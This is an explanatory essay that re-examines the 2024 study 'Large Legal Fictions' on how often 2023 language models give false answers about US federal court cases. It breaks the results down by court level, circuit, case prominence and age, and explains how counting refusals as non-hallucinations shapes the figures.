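# Court level, jurisdiction and case prominence in "Large Legal Fictions"

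## The study and how it measured hallucination

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by choosing likely next words, and some of what they write is false. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. The problem became famous in US law in 2023, when a Manhattan lawyer filed a brief that ChatGPT had largely written. The judge found it full of "bogus judicial decisions", as Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) recounts. The evidence consisted mostly of such stories until Dahl, Magesh and colleagues made the first systematic count in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about federal court cases, and the models answered falsely between 58% and 88% of the time.

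"Large Legal Fictions" appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in final form in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* that June. Its authors were Matthew Dahl, a doctoral and law student at Yale, and Varun Magesh, Mirac Suzgun and Daniel E. Ho of Stanford, where Ho directs a laboratory on regulation and governance. They wanted to measure the overall error rate and find out whether language models are more accurate on some parts of US case law than others, such as California law over Wyoming law, or Justice Antonin Scalia's opinions over Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's. Many products use the same few models, so a gap in one model's knowledge could reappear in every product that uses it, a danger the authors call "monoculture".

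Dahl and colleagues counted only conflicts with the facts of the law as hallucinations, such as the wrong court, author or holding (the legal rule that a case stands for). They did not measure whether a model misdescribed a document that the user had supplied or strayed from the text it was trained on.

### Federal courts and their reporters

Most federal cases begin in a district court, a trial court with one judge, a witness stand and a jury box, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Structure of the Federal Courts*. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, also called a circuit court, where three or more judges review the decision without witnesses or a jury. The Supreme Court is at the top, above 13 courts of appeals and 94 district courts, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Structure of the Federal Judiciary*.

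A decision's place in this order determines which courts must follow it. Supreme Court opinions bind every lower court. A court of appeals binds the lower courts in its own region, so a Ninth Circuit ruling binds a trial judge in Los Angeles but not one in Chicago. Later panels of the same circuit cannot overrule a published panel opinion, as the Department of Justice explains, but the full court can reconsider the question. District court opinions bind no other court. A lawyer who attributes a precedent to the wrong court therefore also misjudges which courts must follow it.

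Each level has its own reporter, the series of volumes in which its opinions appear. Supreme Court cases go into the *U.S. Reports*, appeals cases into the *Federal Reporter* and district court cases into the *Federal Supplement*. A citation gives the volume, the reporter and the first page. *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483, starts on page 483 of volume 347 of the *U.S. Reports*. The decision about the Manhattan lawyer, *Mata v. Avianca*, has the citation 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, in which "F. Supp. 3d" marks it as a district court case.

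Nearly every question included the case's citation, and the abbreviation in the middle of the citation revealed the court's level. For the question "which court decided this case?", a "U.S." citation leaves one possible answer, a *Federal Reporter* citation leaves 13, and a *Federal Supplement* citation leaves 94. The authors therefore expected the question to be harder for cases from lower courts.

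### The sample

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 published cases from each court level. To balance the sample over time and place, they grouped the cases and drew at random within each group. They grouped Supreme Court cases by year, appeals court cases by circuit and year, and district court cases by state and year.

This design suits comparisons between regions and periods, because early decades and states with few cases still contribute to the sample. However, the sample does not reflect what people ask about, since a lawyer is far more likely to need a recent or much-cited precedent than a random opinion from 1880. It also excludes every decision that was not published in the three reporters.

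The cases also cover different periods, from 1794 to 2015 for the Supreme Court, 1895 to 2019 for the appeals courts and 1932 to 2019 for the district courts. Because the sampling aims for balance across years, the typical Supreme Court case in the sample is probably decades older than the typical district court case, so comparing court levels partly means comparing older cases with newer ones.

### Fourteen tasks, four models

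"Large Legal Fictions" uses fourteen kinds of question, which it calls tasks, and sorts them by how much knowledge of the opinion itself each one requires.

| Complexity | What the model had to supply | How the authors checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Whether the case exists; the court; the citation; the author of the opinion | Against a database |
| Moderate | Whether the court affirmed or reversed; a quotation; a case that the opinion cites; the year of overruling | Against a database |
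| High | Whether two cases agree | Against a database |
| High | Factual background; procedural posture; subsequent history; core legal question; central holding | By self-contradiction |

The authors worded the prompts plainly. In one, they asked who wrote the majority opinion in a given case and requested only the judge's first and last name. In another, they asked whether the court had affirmed or reversed the decision below, and in a third, they asked for the central holding in no more than two sentences. They did not ask whether district courts had affirmed or reversed, because those courts seldom hear appeals. They limited the tasks on overruling (279 cases) and on agreement between cases (5,000 pairs) to the Supreme Court.

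The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. All date from 2023, and each answered from its training alone, without a search engine or a legal database. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), a later study of commercial legal research tools, which do look up documents before answering, found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

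For tasks whose answers were checked against a database, Dahl and colleagues asked each question both with a zero-shot prompt, which contained only the question, and with a few-shot prompt, which put sample questions and answers, usually three, before it. The main results come from the few-shot prompts. The main reasons they give are that the samples make models answer in a format a program can read and that they get around the reticence companies train into commercial models.

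### Checking answers against a database

For nine tasks the authors had the right answers on file. They took them from sources such as the Caselaw Access Project, a collection of digitized court opinions, and Shepard's, a service that records how later cases treat earlier ones. They set each model to return its single most probable answer and compared that answer with the record. The hallucination rate is the share of mismatches:

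$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}[\text{response} \neq \text{response}']$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, response′ is the answer on file, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match.

When a model says that it does not know or declines to answer, Dahl and colleagues do not count the response as a hallucination, reasoning that the model has not said anything false. These abstentions still count toward $N$, so a low hallucination rate can mean either that a model knows the law or that it often abstains.

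The quotation task shows that a model can have a low hallucination rate without giving correct answers. When the researchers used a zero-shot prompt to ask GPT-4 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, it hallucinated 0.1% of the time and declined to answer 99.9% of the time. When the prompt included sample answers before the question, it declined only 36.3% of the time and hallucinated 63.7% of the time. The two rates add up to 100% in both setups, so GPT-4 gave practically no correct quotations in either.

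"Large Legal Fictions" describes abstentions as generally rare, which is true for most tasks, but they are common enough to affect GPT-4's overall hallucination rate. A simple average over the published few-shot results suggests that GPT-4 declined about one question in ten, while the other three models almost always answered. The published version counts a refusal as a non-hallucination. In the January preprint, Dahl and colleagues instead dropped refusals from the analysis. If a model gets 100 questions, declines 50, answers 40 falsely and answers 10 correctly, its rate is 40% under the published rule and 80% under the preprint's. Using the preprint's rule would raise GPT-4's overall rate from 58% to roughly 65%, so part of its lead over the other models comes from declining to answer.

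The headline hallucination rates pool the tasks whose answers were checked against a database. In the published version, they range from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The preprint reported a range of 69% (GPT-3.5) to 88%. Its minimum was higher mainly because it did not include GPT-4.

These averages depend heavily on the mix of questions. A blind guess between "affirm" and "reverse" is wrong about half the time, whereas a blind guess at an author is nearly always wrong. All the cases in the existence task were real, so a model that always answers yes gets a perfect score. GPT-3.5 came close to that score, but it also answered yes for 80% of the plausible appeals cases that Dahl and colleagues invented as a control. Llama 2, when given the sample answers, denied the existence of essentially all 15,000 real cases, and those denials count toward its 88%. The range from 58% to 88% therefore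 describes this set of questions and is a poor estimate of how often a user with an ordinary legal question would have received a false answer.

### Checking answers against each other

No database lists the correct two-sentence summary of a case's holding, so for the five remaining tasks the authors asked each question twice, using zero-shot prompts and setting the models to vary their wording and content. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one must be false. The authors used GPT-4 to look for contradictions and tested 100 cases per court level instead of 5,000. With so few cases, many of the estimates have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

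The published formula treats the share of contradictory pairs as a lower bound on the true rate:

$$\pi \geq \hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}[\text{response}^{(1)} \neq \text{response}^{(2)}]$$

Checking a model's answers for contradictions misses any mistake that the model repeats. When asked what happened to a case after the Supreme Court had ruled, GPT-4 contradicted itself only 8% of the time, because it tended to reply that the litigation had ended there. Many such cases actually go back to a lower court.

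Strictly, the bound applies to the share of cases in which at least one of the two answers is false, not to the share of single answers that are false. A model that is right 60% of the time, independently on each try, will give one right and one wrong answer to 48% of questions, which is more than its error rate of 40%. The distinction would matter if contradictions were the main source of error in this dataset, but the evidence below suggests that they were not.

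The method also relies on GPT-4 to judge answers, including its own. To test GPT-4's judgments, two of the authors independently coded the answers to 100 queries by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 between GPT-4 and one author, 0.77 between GPT-4 and the other, and 0.79 between the two authors. GPT-4 was about as good as a human expert at spotting contradictions, but the check did not test whether the answers were true.

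Models contradicted themselves about the central holding in 60% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and the court level. For comparison, Dahl and colleagues cite an earlier test by Niels Mündler and others in which GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on about 14% of general-knowledge questions.

### The Princeton recheck

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), researchers at Princeton, compared 300 model-written holdings from the *Large Legal Fictions* dataset with the opinions in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They wanted real examples of models misstating a case, to use in a test for software that detects false legal citations. They confirmed 42 of the holdings as correct.

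The 42 correct answers are 14% of the 300, but because of how the 300 were chosen, this doesn't mean that the models got 86% of holdings wrong. The dataset holds answers from four models about 300 cases, and Liu and colleagues kept one answer per case. Where they had a choice, they preferred answers that the original study had labeled free of hallucination, because they wanted a more balanced test set. This preference should, if anything, have raised the number of correct answers. The 42 also come from an unknown mix of models, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for any one model.

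The recheck shows that the self-contradiction method missed many false holdings. The method had labeled 115 of the 300 holdings clean because the model's two answers did not contradict each other. Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of those 115, or 63%, were false.

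## Supreme Court, appeals courts and district courts

Dahl and colleagues pooled the tasks whose answers they had on file and found that all four models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases, more on appeals court cases and the most on district court cases. They considered this partly encouraging, since Supreme Court precedents have the widest authority. It also worried them, because most litigants never appear before the Supreme Court and might have more use for accurate information about their local district court.

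The researchers suspect training data explains much of the gap between court levels. Daniel Ho gave that reason in an interview for Marketplace's *AI can't handle the truth when it comes to the law* (2024), and Stanford HAI's summary suggests that models do better on cases that people cite and discuss more often. "Large Legal Fictions" did not examine the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

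The gap could also arise because a question is harder to guess at one level than at another, or because a model refuses to answer more often at one level than at another. The published tables are detailed enough to check both explanations. Dahl and colleagues do not print the averages below, which are simple means of the rates in their tables. Each set of three figures lists the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, in that order. The rates come from few-shot prompts unless the text says otherwise.

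### The question about the court

The pooled error rates do not cover the same questions at every level. Dahl and colleagues asked six questions at all three levels: whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation, its author, a quotation from it and a case that it cites. The pooled rates for the higher courts also include questions that random guessing would get right about half the time, which lowers the average error rate. Llama 2, for example, had an average error rate of 80.4% on the six shared questions at the Supreme Court level. Including the questions about whether the court affirmed or reversed and whether two cases agree lowers that to 72.8%, while its district court average stays at 97.6%.

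The six shared tasks allow a fairer comparison, but one of them, naming the court that decided a case, is easier by design for Supreme Court cases. A model can identify the Supreme Court from "U.S." in the citation even if it has never encountered the case. On this task, GPT-4 was wrong 0% of the time for Supreme Court cases, 49.1% for appeals court cases and 83.1% for district court cases.

GPT-4 knew something about the lower courts, since it did much better than random guessing, which would be wrong 92.3% of the time among the 13 appeals courts and 98.9% of the time among the 94 district courts. But identifying the district court also requires a finer distinction, because a model that correctly placed a case in New York would still have to choose among that state's four districts.

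In the district court results for this task, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 have identical error rates to three decimal places, 0.815 with zero-shot prompts and 0.870 with few-shot prompts. Their calibration errors for this task, listed in a separate table, are also the same. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this exactly, so one model's answers may have ended up under both names.

Leaving out the court question changes the picture considerably:

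| Model | Error rate on all six tasks (%) | Error rate without the court question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 / 60.8 / 62.4 | 67.0 / 63.1 / 58.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.9 / 75.4 / 78.6 | 68.3 / 77.6 / 76.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 61.1 / 78.1 / 80.4 | 73.3 / 79.6 / 79.7 |
| Llama 2 | 80.4 / 94.5 / 97.6 | 96.4 / 99.8 / 99.7 |

Across all six tasks, every model follows the order that "Large Legal Fictions" describes. When the court question is excluded, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 still do better on Supreme Court cases, but their appeals court and district court averages differ by less than one percentage point. GPT-4's order reverses completely, and it appears to do best on district court cases.

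Dahl and colleagues also report that models are worse calibrated on lower-court cases, meaning that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether its answer is right. They estimated confidence by drawing ten more answers to each question and counting how many matched the model's main answer. For GPT-4, this claim too rests largely on the court question, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0 percentage points for the Supreme Court, 34.5 for the appeals courts and 14.5 for the district courts. On the existence, citation and author questions, the gap shrank at each step down from the Supreme Court.

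### Refusals

GPT-4 appears to do better on district court cases mostly because it declines to answer more often. The clearest example is the citation task, in which the model is given only the name of a case and must supply the volume, reporter and page. GPT-4's error rate fell from 68.9% for Supreme Court cases to 46.8% for appeals court cases and 27.0% for district court cases, while its abstention rate rose from 17.5% to 52.7% and then 72.9%.

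Because the study counts an abstention as a non-hallucination, each refusal lowers the error rate just as a correct answer would. To find how often GPT-4 was wrong when it did answer, divide the error rate by the share of questions it attempted:

$$\text{error rate among attempted answers} = \frac{\text{error rate}}{1 - \text{abstention rate}}$$

For the three levels, this gives:

$$\frac{0.689}{1-0.175} \approx 0.835 \qquad \frac{0.468}{1-0.527} \approx 0.989 \qquad \frac{0.270}{1-0.729} \approx 0.996$$

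Out of every 1,000 cases, GPT-4 gave the right citation for about 136 from the Supreme Court, 5 from the appeals courts and 1 from the district courts. Yet its published error rate is lowest for the district courts, because it refused most often where it had the fewest right answers. Refusing in such cases is useful, but the resulting low error rate doesn't measure how much district court law the model knows.

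Newer models can also make fewer errors by declining to answer, without giving more correct answers. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models a legal question based on a real opinion and asked them to recall the cases that the opinion cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. In a follow-up with three open models, the prompt included an instruction not to guess. Llama 3.1 8B then declined 37.3% of the time and gave fewer misleading answers, but its score for correct citations stayed close to zero.

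A related problem is that the quotation task cannot show whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 knows one court level's cases better than another's. GPT-4 gave practically no correct quotations at any level. It answered wrongly for 85.4% of Supreme Court cases and abstained on the other 14.6%, while for district court cases it answered wrongly for 74.3% and abstained on 25.7%. Its error rate therefore varied only with how often it abstained. GPT-3.5 was wrong 100% of the time at all three levels.

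The table below counts correct answers to the citation, author and cited-case questions, which avoids the problem of refusals. It leaves out the existence question, which a model can get right by always saying yes, as well as the quotation task and the court question.

| Model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.7% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
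| PaLM 2 | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 | 5.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

By this measure, all four models did much better on Supreme Court cases than on appeals or district court cases. The lower two levels had no consistent order. GPT-4 gave more correct answers about district court cases, GPT-3.5 gave more about appeals court cases, and the other two models gave almost none about either.

Part of the Supreme Court's lead could come from easier questions. The author question includes the year of the decision, and only about nine justices sit at a time, so a model that can identify the sitting justices has a fair chance of guessing the author. The citation question has no such short list of possible answers, yet GPT-3.5 answered it correctly 35.7% of the time for the Supreme Court, 7.4% for the appeals courts and 0.4% for the district courts. Ambiguity may add to that drop, since many lower court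 cases share a name such as *United States v. Smith*. The mix of old and new cases probably doesn't explain the lead, because very old Supreme Court cases were among those the models handled worst.

### Invented cases and invented dissents

Whether a case exists is a yes-or-no question at every court level, so the number of courts or judges does not affect the odds of guessing correctly. For the fake cases in their control test, Dahl and colleagues made up plausible party names and added a citation in the right reporter for the court level, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262" for an appeals court.

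A model might accept more invented cases at one court level simply because it answers yes more often there. Comparing how often it accepts invented cases with how often it rejects real ones helps to check for this. All the figures below come from zero-shot prompts.

| Model | Denied a real case (%) | Accepted an invented case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.4 / 23.7 / 17.4 | 0.0 / 3.4 / 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 66.1 / 79.9 / 96.8 |
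| PaLM 2 | 5.4 / 2.5 / 1.6 | 17.1 / 67.4 / 70.6 |
| Llama 2 | 30.3 / 15.7 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

The journal version of "Large Legal Fictions" gives GPT-3.5's rate of denying real Supreme Court cases as 0.04, or 4%, while the April 2024 manuscript gives it as 0.004. The standard error of 0.001 fits the lower figure.

PaLM 2 shows the largest gap between the Supreme Court and the lower courts. It accepted 17.1% of invented Supreme Court cases and 67.4% of invented appeals court cases. It also accepted about three percentage points more of the real cases at the appeals level, but that increase is far too small to explain the difference. GPT-3.5 got worse at telling real cases from invented ones at each lower level. For the district courts, it accepted 99.9% of the real cases and 96.8% of the invented ones, so a yes gave almost no information about whether a case was real.

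GPT-4 and Llama 2 do not follow this pattern. GPT-4 accepted slightly more invented cases from the lower courts than from the Supreme Court, but it also denied fewer real cases from the district courts than from the Supreme Court. The gap between its acceptance rates for real and invented cases was nearly the same at all three levels, at 79.6 percentage points for the Supreme Court, 72.9 for the appeals courts and 76.0 for the district courts. Llama 2 rejected every invented case and recognized real cases most often when they came from the appeals courts.

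Dahl and colleagues attribute the results for GPT-4 and Llama 2 to a preference for denying that any case exists. This explanation fits Llama 2's few-shot results, but it fits the zero-shot results poorly, because both models accepted most real cases and almost no invented ones. The models may have recognized the real cases, but even a model with no knowledge of the reporter might have thought an invented name like "SolarFlare Technologies" looked made up.

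"Large Legal Fictions" also tested false premises by asking what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote, using 1,000 cases each from the Supreme Court and the appeals courts. GPT-4 accepted the premise 69.1% of the time for the Supreme Court and 84.2% for the appeals courts, while GPT-3.5 accepted it 33.8% and 40.8% of the time. PaLM 2 nearly always accepted the premise at both levels, and Llama 2 almost never did, often because it denied that the case or the judge existed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 thus did clearly better on Supreme Court cases, on a question with no list of possible answers to choose from. The test did not cover district courts, where a single judge normally decides the case and there is nobody to dissent.

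### Questions about the content of opinions

The remaining comparison uses the five tasks that "Large Legal Fictions" checked by looking for self-contradiction, such as stating the facts or central holding of a case. For these tasks, a higher figure means the model gave conflicting answers about more cases.

| Model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.6% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
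| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 83.0% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama 2 | 85.8% | 84.8% | 83.4% |

GPT-4 contradicted itself much less about Supreme Court cases than about appeals and district court cases, and there was almost no difference between the two lower levels. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself least about district court cases. PaLM 2 contradicted itself slightly more at each lower court level and Llama 2 slightly less, but both changes are small for samples of 100 cases per level.

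Dahl and colleagues warn that the subsequent history task makes GPT-4 look better on Supreme Court cases than it is. Without that task, GPT-4's average hallucination rates rise to 52.5% for the Supreme Court, 76.3% for appeals courts and 74.3% for district courts. The Supreme Court rate is still more than 20 percentage points lower than the others, so the task accounts for only a small part of the gap.

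This method misses repeated mistakes, so it can also hide differences between courts. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 might have made fewer false statements about Supreme Court cases while contradicting themselves at least as often, though the results give no evidence of this.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison of all three federal court levels. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) restates the original finding and suggests that training data contains less material about lower court cases, since most cases never reach the Supreme Court.

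The closest later comparison is from Australia, but it compares levels of law rather than levels of court. *Place Matters* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 56.0% for questions about family law, which is mostly federal there, and 68.0% for questions about crime and traffic, which fall mostly under state law in New South Wales. This is consistent with the idea that models know less about law that applies to a smaller area. However, the two subjects differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the level of government.

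Other studies show that models have changed a great deal since 2023, but they don't break down their results by court. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached to the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates are not comparable with those in "Large Legal Fictions", because a model drafting a document can select cases it has learned, whereas Dahl and colleagues chose the cases they asked about.

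Newer models can also identify many holdings from a citation alone. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a case's citation and five possible holdings. The strongest models chose the right one about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. Choosing a holding from a list is easier than stating it from memory, but the result suggests that these models know much more case law than the 2023 models did.

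Refusals would still complicate a new comparison between courts. In Demir's main experiment, the models also saw the passage that cited the case and could answer that none of the holdings was right. When the correct holding was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong one 37.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for GPT-4o-mini. With differences that large, counting only false answers could again make a model's willingness to decline look like knowledge of a particular court.

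## Circuit, case prominence and case age

The 13 courts of appeals have equal rank and share a reporter, so comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing court levels. Dahl and colleagues compared them on a map that pools all four models and all the appeals court tasks with answers on file. They used only cases from 1982 onward because the youngest circuit, the Federal Circuit, dates from that year.

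The models made the fewest errors on cases from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and nearby states. They also did well on cases from the Second Circuit (New York and its neighbors), the Third (Pennsylvania and its neighbors) and the First (Maine and its neighbors). They did worse on cases from the center of the country and worst on cases from the D.C. Circuit.

"Large Legal Fictions" connects the good results for the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits with their influence. The Second has shaped financial law, the Third includes Delaware, the legal home of many corporations, and the Ninth handles more cases than any other circuit. The D.C. Circuit does not fit this explanation, because lawyers generally consider it the most influential circuit.

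The differences between circuits are also small. The map's color scale runs from about 68% to 76%, so even in the best circuit about two thirds of the answers were false. The map shows no margins of error. If the sampling spread the 5,000 appeals cases evenly over circuits and years, each circuit contributed about 130 cases from 1982 onward. That is probably enough to distinguish the top of the ranking from the bottom, but not circuits with adjacent ranks.

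The appendix to "Large Legal Fictions" includes a second map with no cutoff year. The Ninth and Second Circuits still have the best results, but the Federal and Eleventh Circuits look better than on the first map. Dahl and colleagues attribute this to the age of the two courts, which date from the early 1980s and so have only newer cases. A third map shows district court results by state. Results were particularly good for New York, as its prominence would suggest, but also for Hawaii and Idaho. Those two states have one district court each, so a model that can infer the state from the case name has only one court to choose from. Many other states also have a single district, however, so this can't fully explain the results for Hawaii and Idaho.

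### How guessing could produce the map

Suppose a model answers "Ninth Circuit" whenever it is asked which court decided an appeals case. It will make no errors on Ninth Circuit cases and be wrong about every case from the other 12 circuits. The Ninth Circuit will have the lowest error rate, although the model has no information about any of the cases.

The map pools seven tasks. If they have equal weight, a gap of 56 percentage points on the court question alone would produce the map's whole range:

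$$\frac{56 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0}{7} = 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

A gap that large is possible because the four models were wrong on the court question 63% of the time on average, so the rate could have been, for example, 30% in one circuit and 86% in another. The models also almost never declined to answer this question, so they output a guess when they lacked the information.

On most of the other tasks, error rates can't vary much between circuits. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 were wrong at least 98.8% of the time when asked for an appeals case's citation, its author, a quotation from it or a case that it cites. On the existence question, PaLM 2 was almost always right and Llama 2 was always wrong. These rates cover all years, but they are so extreme that the results since 1982 can't be very different. For these two models, nearly all the variation on the map must therefore come from the questions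 about which court decided the case and whether it affirmed or reversed. Guessing habits can also affect the affirm-or-reverse question, since a model that always answers "affirm" may do better on circuits that affirm more often.

GPT-4's hallucination rate could vary more across circuits, but this was partly because it declined to answer so many of the citation and quotation questions. A circuit where it declined more often would show a lower hallucination rate on the map.

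In their analysis of confidence, Dahl and colleagues note that the models named the most prominent courts and judges too often, which is some direct evidence of guessing habits. This could help explain the D.C. Circuit's last place, if the models seldom chose it when guessing. The D.C. Circuit also hears many challenges to federal agencies, and a name like *Sierra Club v. EPA* could belong to a case from almost any circuit.

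The models' raw responses are public, so other researchers could settle the question. For each model, they would need a table comparing the circuit it named with the circuit that decided the case. If the model also gave "Ninth Circuit" as a wrong answer for many cases from elsewhere, its good results on Ninth Circuit cases would partly reflect a habit of giving that answer. A new map that left out the task of naming the court and counted correct answers would show whether the models know more about some circuits' cases.

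### Case prominence

To study prominence, Dahl and colleagues looked only at Supreme Court cases. They ranked them by PageRank, a measure that Google's founders developed for web pages. Applied to law, it gives a case a high score if many other cases cite it, and a citation counts for more when it comes from a case that has a high score itself and cites few others. The standard formula is:

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{j \text{ cites } i} \frac{PR(j)}{L(j)}$$

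Here $PR(i)$ is the score of case $i$, $N$ is the number of cases in the network, and $L(j)$ is the number of cases that case $j$ cites. The constant $d$, usually 0.85, sets how much of the score depends on citations, and the rest of the score is the same for every case.

Take a network of three cases. Case A is the oldest and cites nothing, B cites A, and C cites both A and B. By a common convention, a case that cites nothing counts as citing every case in the network, including itself, so $L(A) = 3$. The scores then have to satisfy three equations:

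$$A = 0.05 + 0.85\left(\frac{A}{3} + B + \frac{C}{2}\right)$$

$$B = 0.05 + 0.85\left(\frac{A}{3} + \frac{C}{2}\right)$$

$$C = 0.05 + 0.85\left(\frac{A}{3}\right)$$

The solution is about 0.52 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.20 for C. Case A scores highest because both later cases cite it, and C scores lowest because it is the newest and no case has cited it yet.

"Large Legal Fictions" takes its prominence scores from the Caselaw Access Project, which expresses them as percentiles. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the error rate began to fall much more steeply at around the 90th percentile. The paper's brief description does not specify whether the percentile compares a case with other Supreme Court cases or with all the cases in the collection. If the comparison is with all the cases, far more than a tenth of Supreme Court cases could lie above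 that point.

Llama 2 did not show the bend, probably because it had so few correct answers to begin with.

This finding is more reliable than the circuit map. The court question has only one possible answer for Supreme Court cases, and the models almost never got it wrong, so it can't have created the trend. Refusals may even have hidden part of the trend. If GPT-4 declined to answer more often on obscure cases, as it did on citations from the lower courts, its error rate on those cases would look too low. Guessing could still affect results on the author question, since a model that names certain justices more often will do better on the cases they wrote. The result also doesn't show that models answer more accurately about famous district court cases than obscure ones, because "Large Legal Fictions" did not test prominence in the lower courts.

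### Case age

The models made the most errors on the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases and the fewest on those of the Warren Court (1953–1969). Dahl and colleagues conclude that a model's best performance may lag several years behind current law, and that models may miss very old cases that still apply.

"Large Legal Fictions" says in its introduction that models do better on "newer" cases. For the Supreme Court, that is true for most of the period since 1794, but the trend reverses in recent decades. The claim may fit the appeals courts better, because the paper's explanation for the Eleventh and Federal Circuits assumes that the models did better on newer appeals cases. However, the paper includes no age curve for the lower courts.

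A likely reason for the weak results on recent cases is that courts, scholars and journalists had had much less time to write about a case from 2012 than about one from 1962. Training cutoffs do not explain the results, because the sample of Supreme Court cases ends in 2015 and all four models date from 2023.

Under that explanation, the effect of age is partly an effect of prominence. New cases, like case C in the example, have few citations because later courts have had little time to cite them. Very old cases have had plenty of time, but many deal with questions that courts no longer face. The Warren Court's cases are old enough to have decades of citations, and courts still use many of them. The age curve might therefore mostly reflect prominence, or the prominence curve might mostly reflect age.

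Dahl and colleagues plotted case prominence and case age separately, so the two relationships can't be distinguished from their results. Researchers could separate them by comparing cases from the same decade with different PageRank scores, and cases with similar scores from different decades. Old cases may also be harder for reasons unrelated to prominence. Lawyers long cited early Supreme Court volumes by the name of the person who compiled them, as in "1 Cranch 137", so a model would not have learned the modern citation from much of the older writing.

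Old language may be another obstacle. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that overruled earlier cases and asked which cases they overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named all of them. The two best models did as follows:

| Year of the overruling opinion | Number of case pairs | GPT-5 correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro correct |
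|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 53.8% | 72.3% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82.5% | 74.7% |

GPT-5 did much worse on older opinions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well in the two later periods. The figures for the earliest period are rough because it has only 17 pairs. The test mainly measured reading, since the models were given the opinion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that archaic terms and unfamiliar ways of citing cases caused the difficulty, which could also affect how well a model learns from old opinions during training. The last period includes both Warren Court cases and recent ones, so the test can't show whether the recent ones are harder.

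A small test from India offers some evidence that recent law can be difficult for a model even when it falls well within the training period. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) wrote 60 short contract law scenarios and gave them to ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity, which searches the web. The systems answered 80% to 100% correctly on two groups of questions about long-settled doctrine. On ten questions about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five.

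The amendment limited judges' discretion to refuse to order a party to carry out a contract. John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments from before the change outweighed the newer material in training, but could not examine the training data. Ten questions are also too few for firm conclusions, and part of the test concerned how the amendment applies to older contracts, which Indian courts had not settled.

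### How often a fact appears in training text

Daniel Ho's explanation for the gap between court levels, that models learn best what appears most in their training data, could also apply to prominence and age. Research outside law strongly supports the explanation. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a general-knowledge question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to more than 55%.

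To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers measured how well people answered similar questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the rarest facts. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a set of test questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data, which is good evidence that the documents caused the better answers. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that do not exist, describes the link between rarity and hallucination as well established.

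When few documents contained both the subject and the answer, counting the documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. PageRank has a similar weakness, because it measures how central a case is and not what people write about it. An opinion that cites a Supreme Court case normally gives its name, volume, reporter and page, so each such citation helps a model learn the answer to the citation question. The citing opinion usually does not name the justice who wrote the earlier one. If training frequency explains the prominence effect, the effect should be stronger for citations than for authors. Researchers could check this with the released responses.

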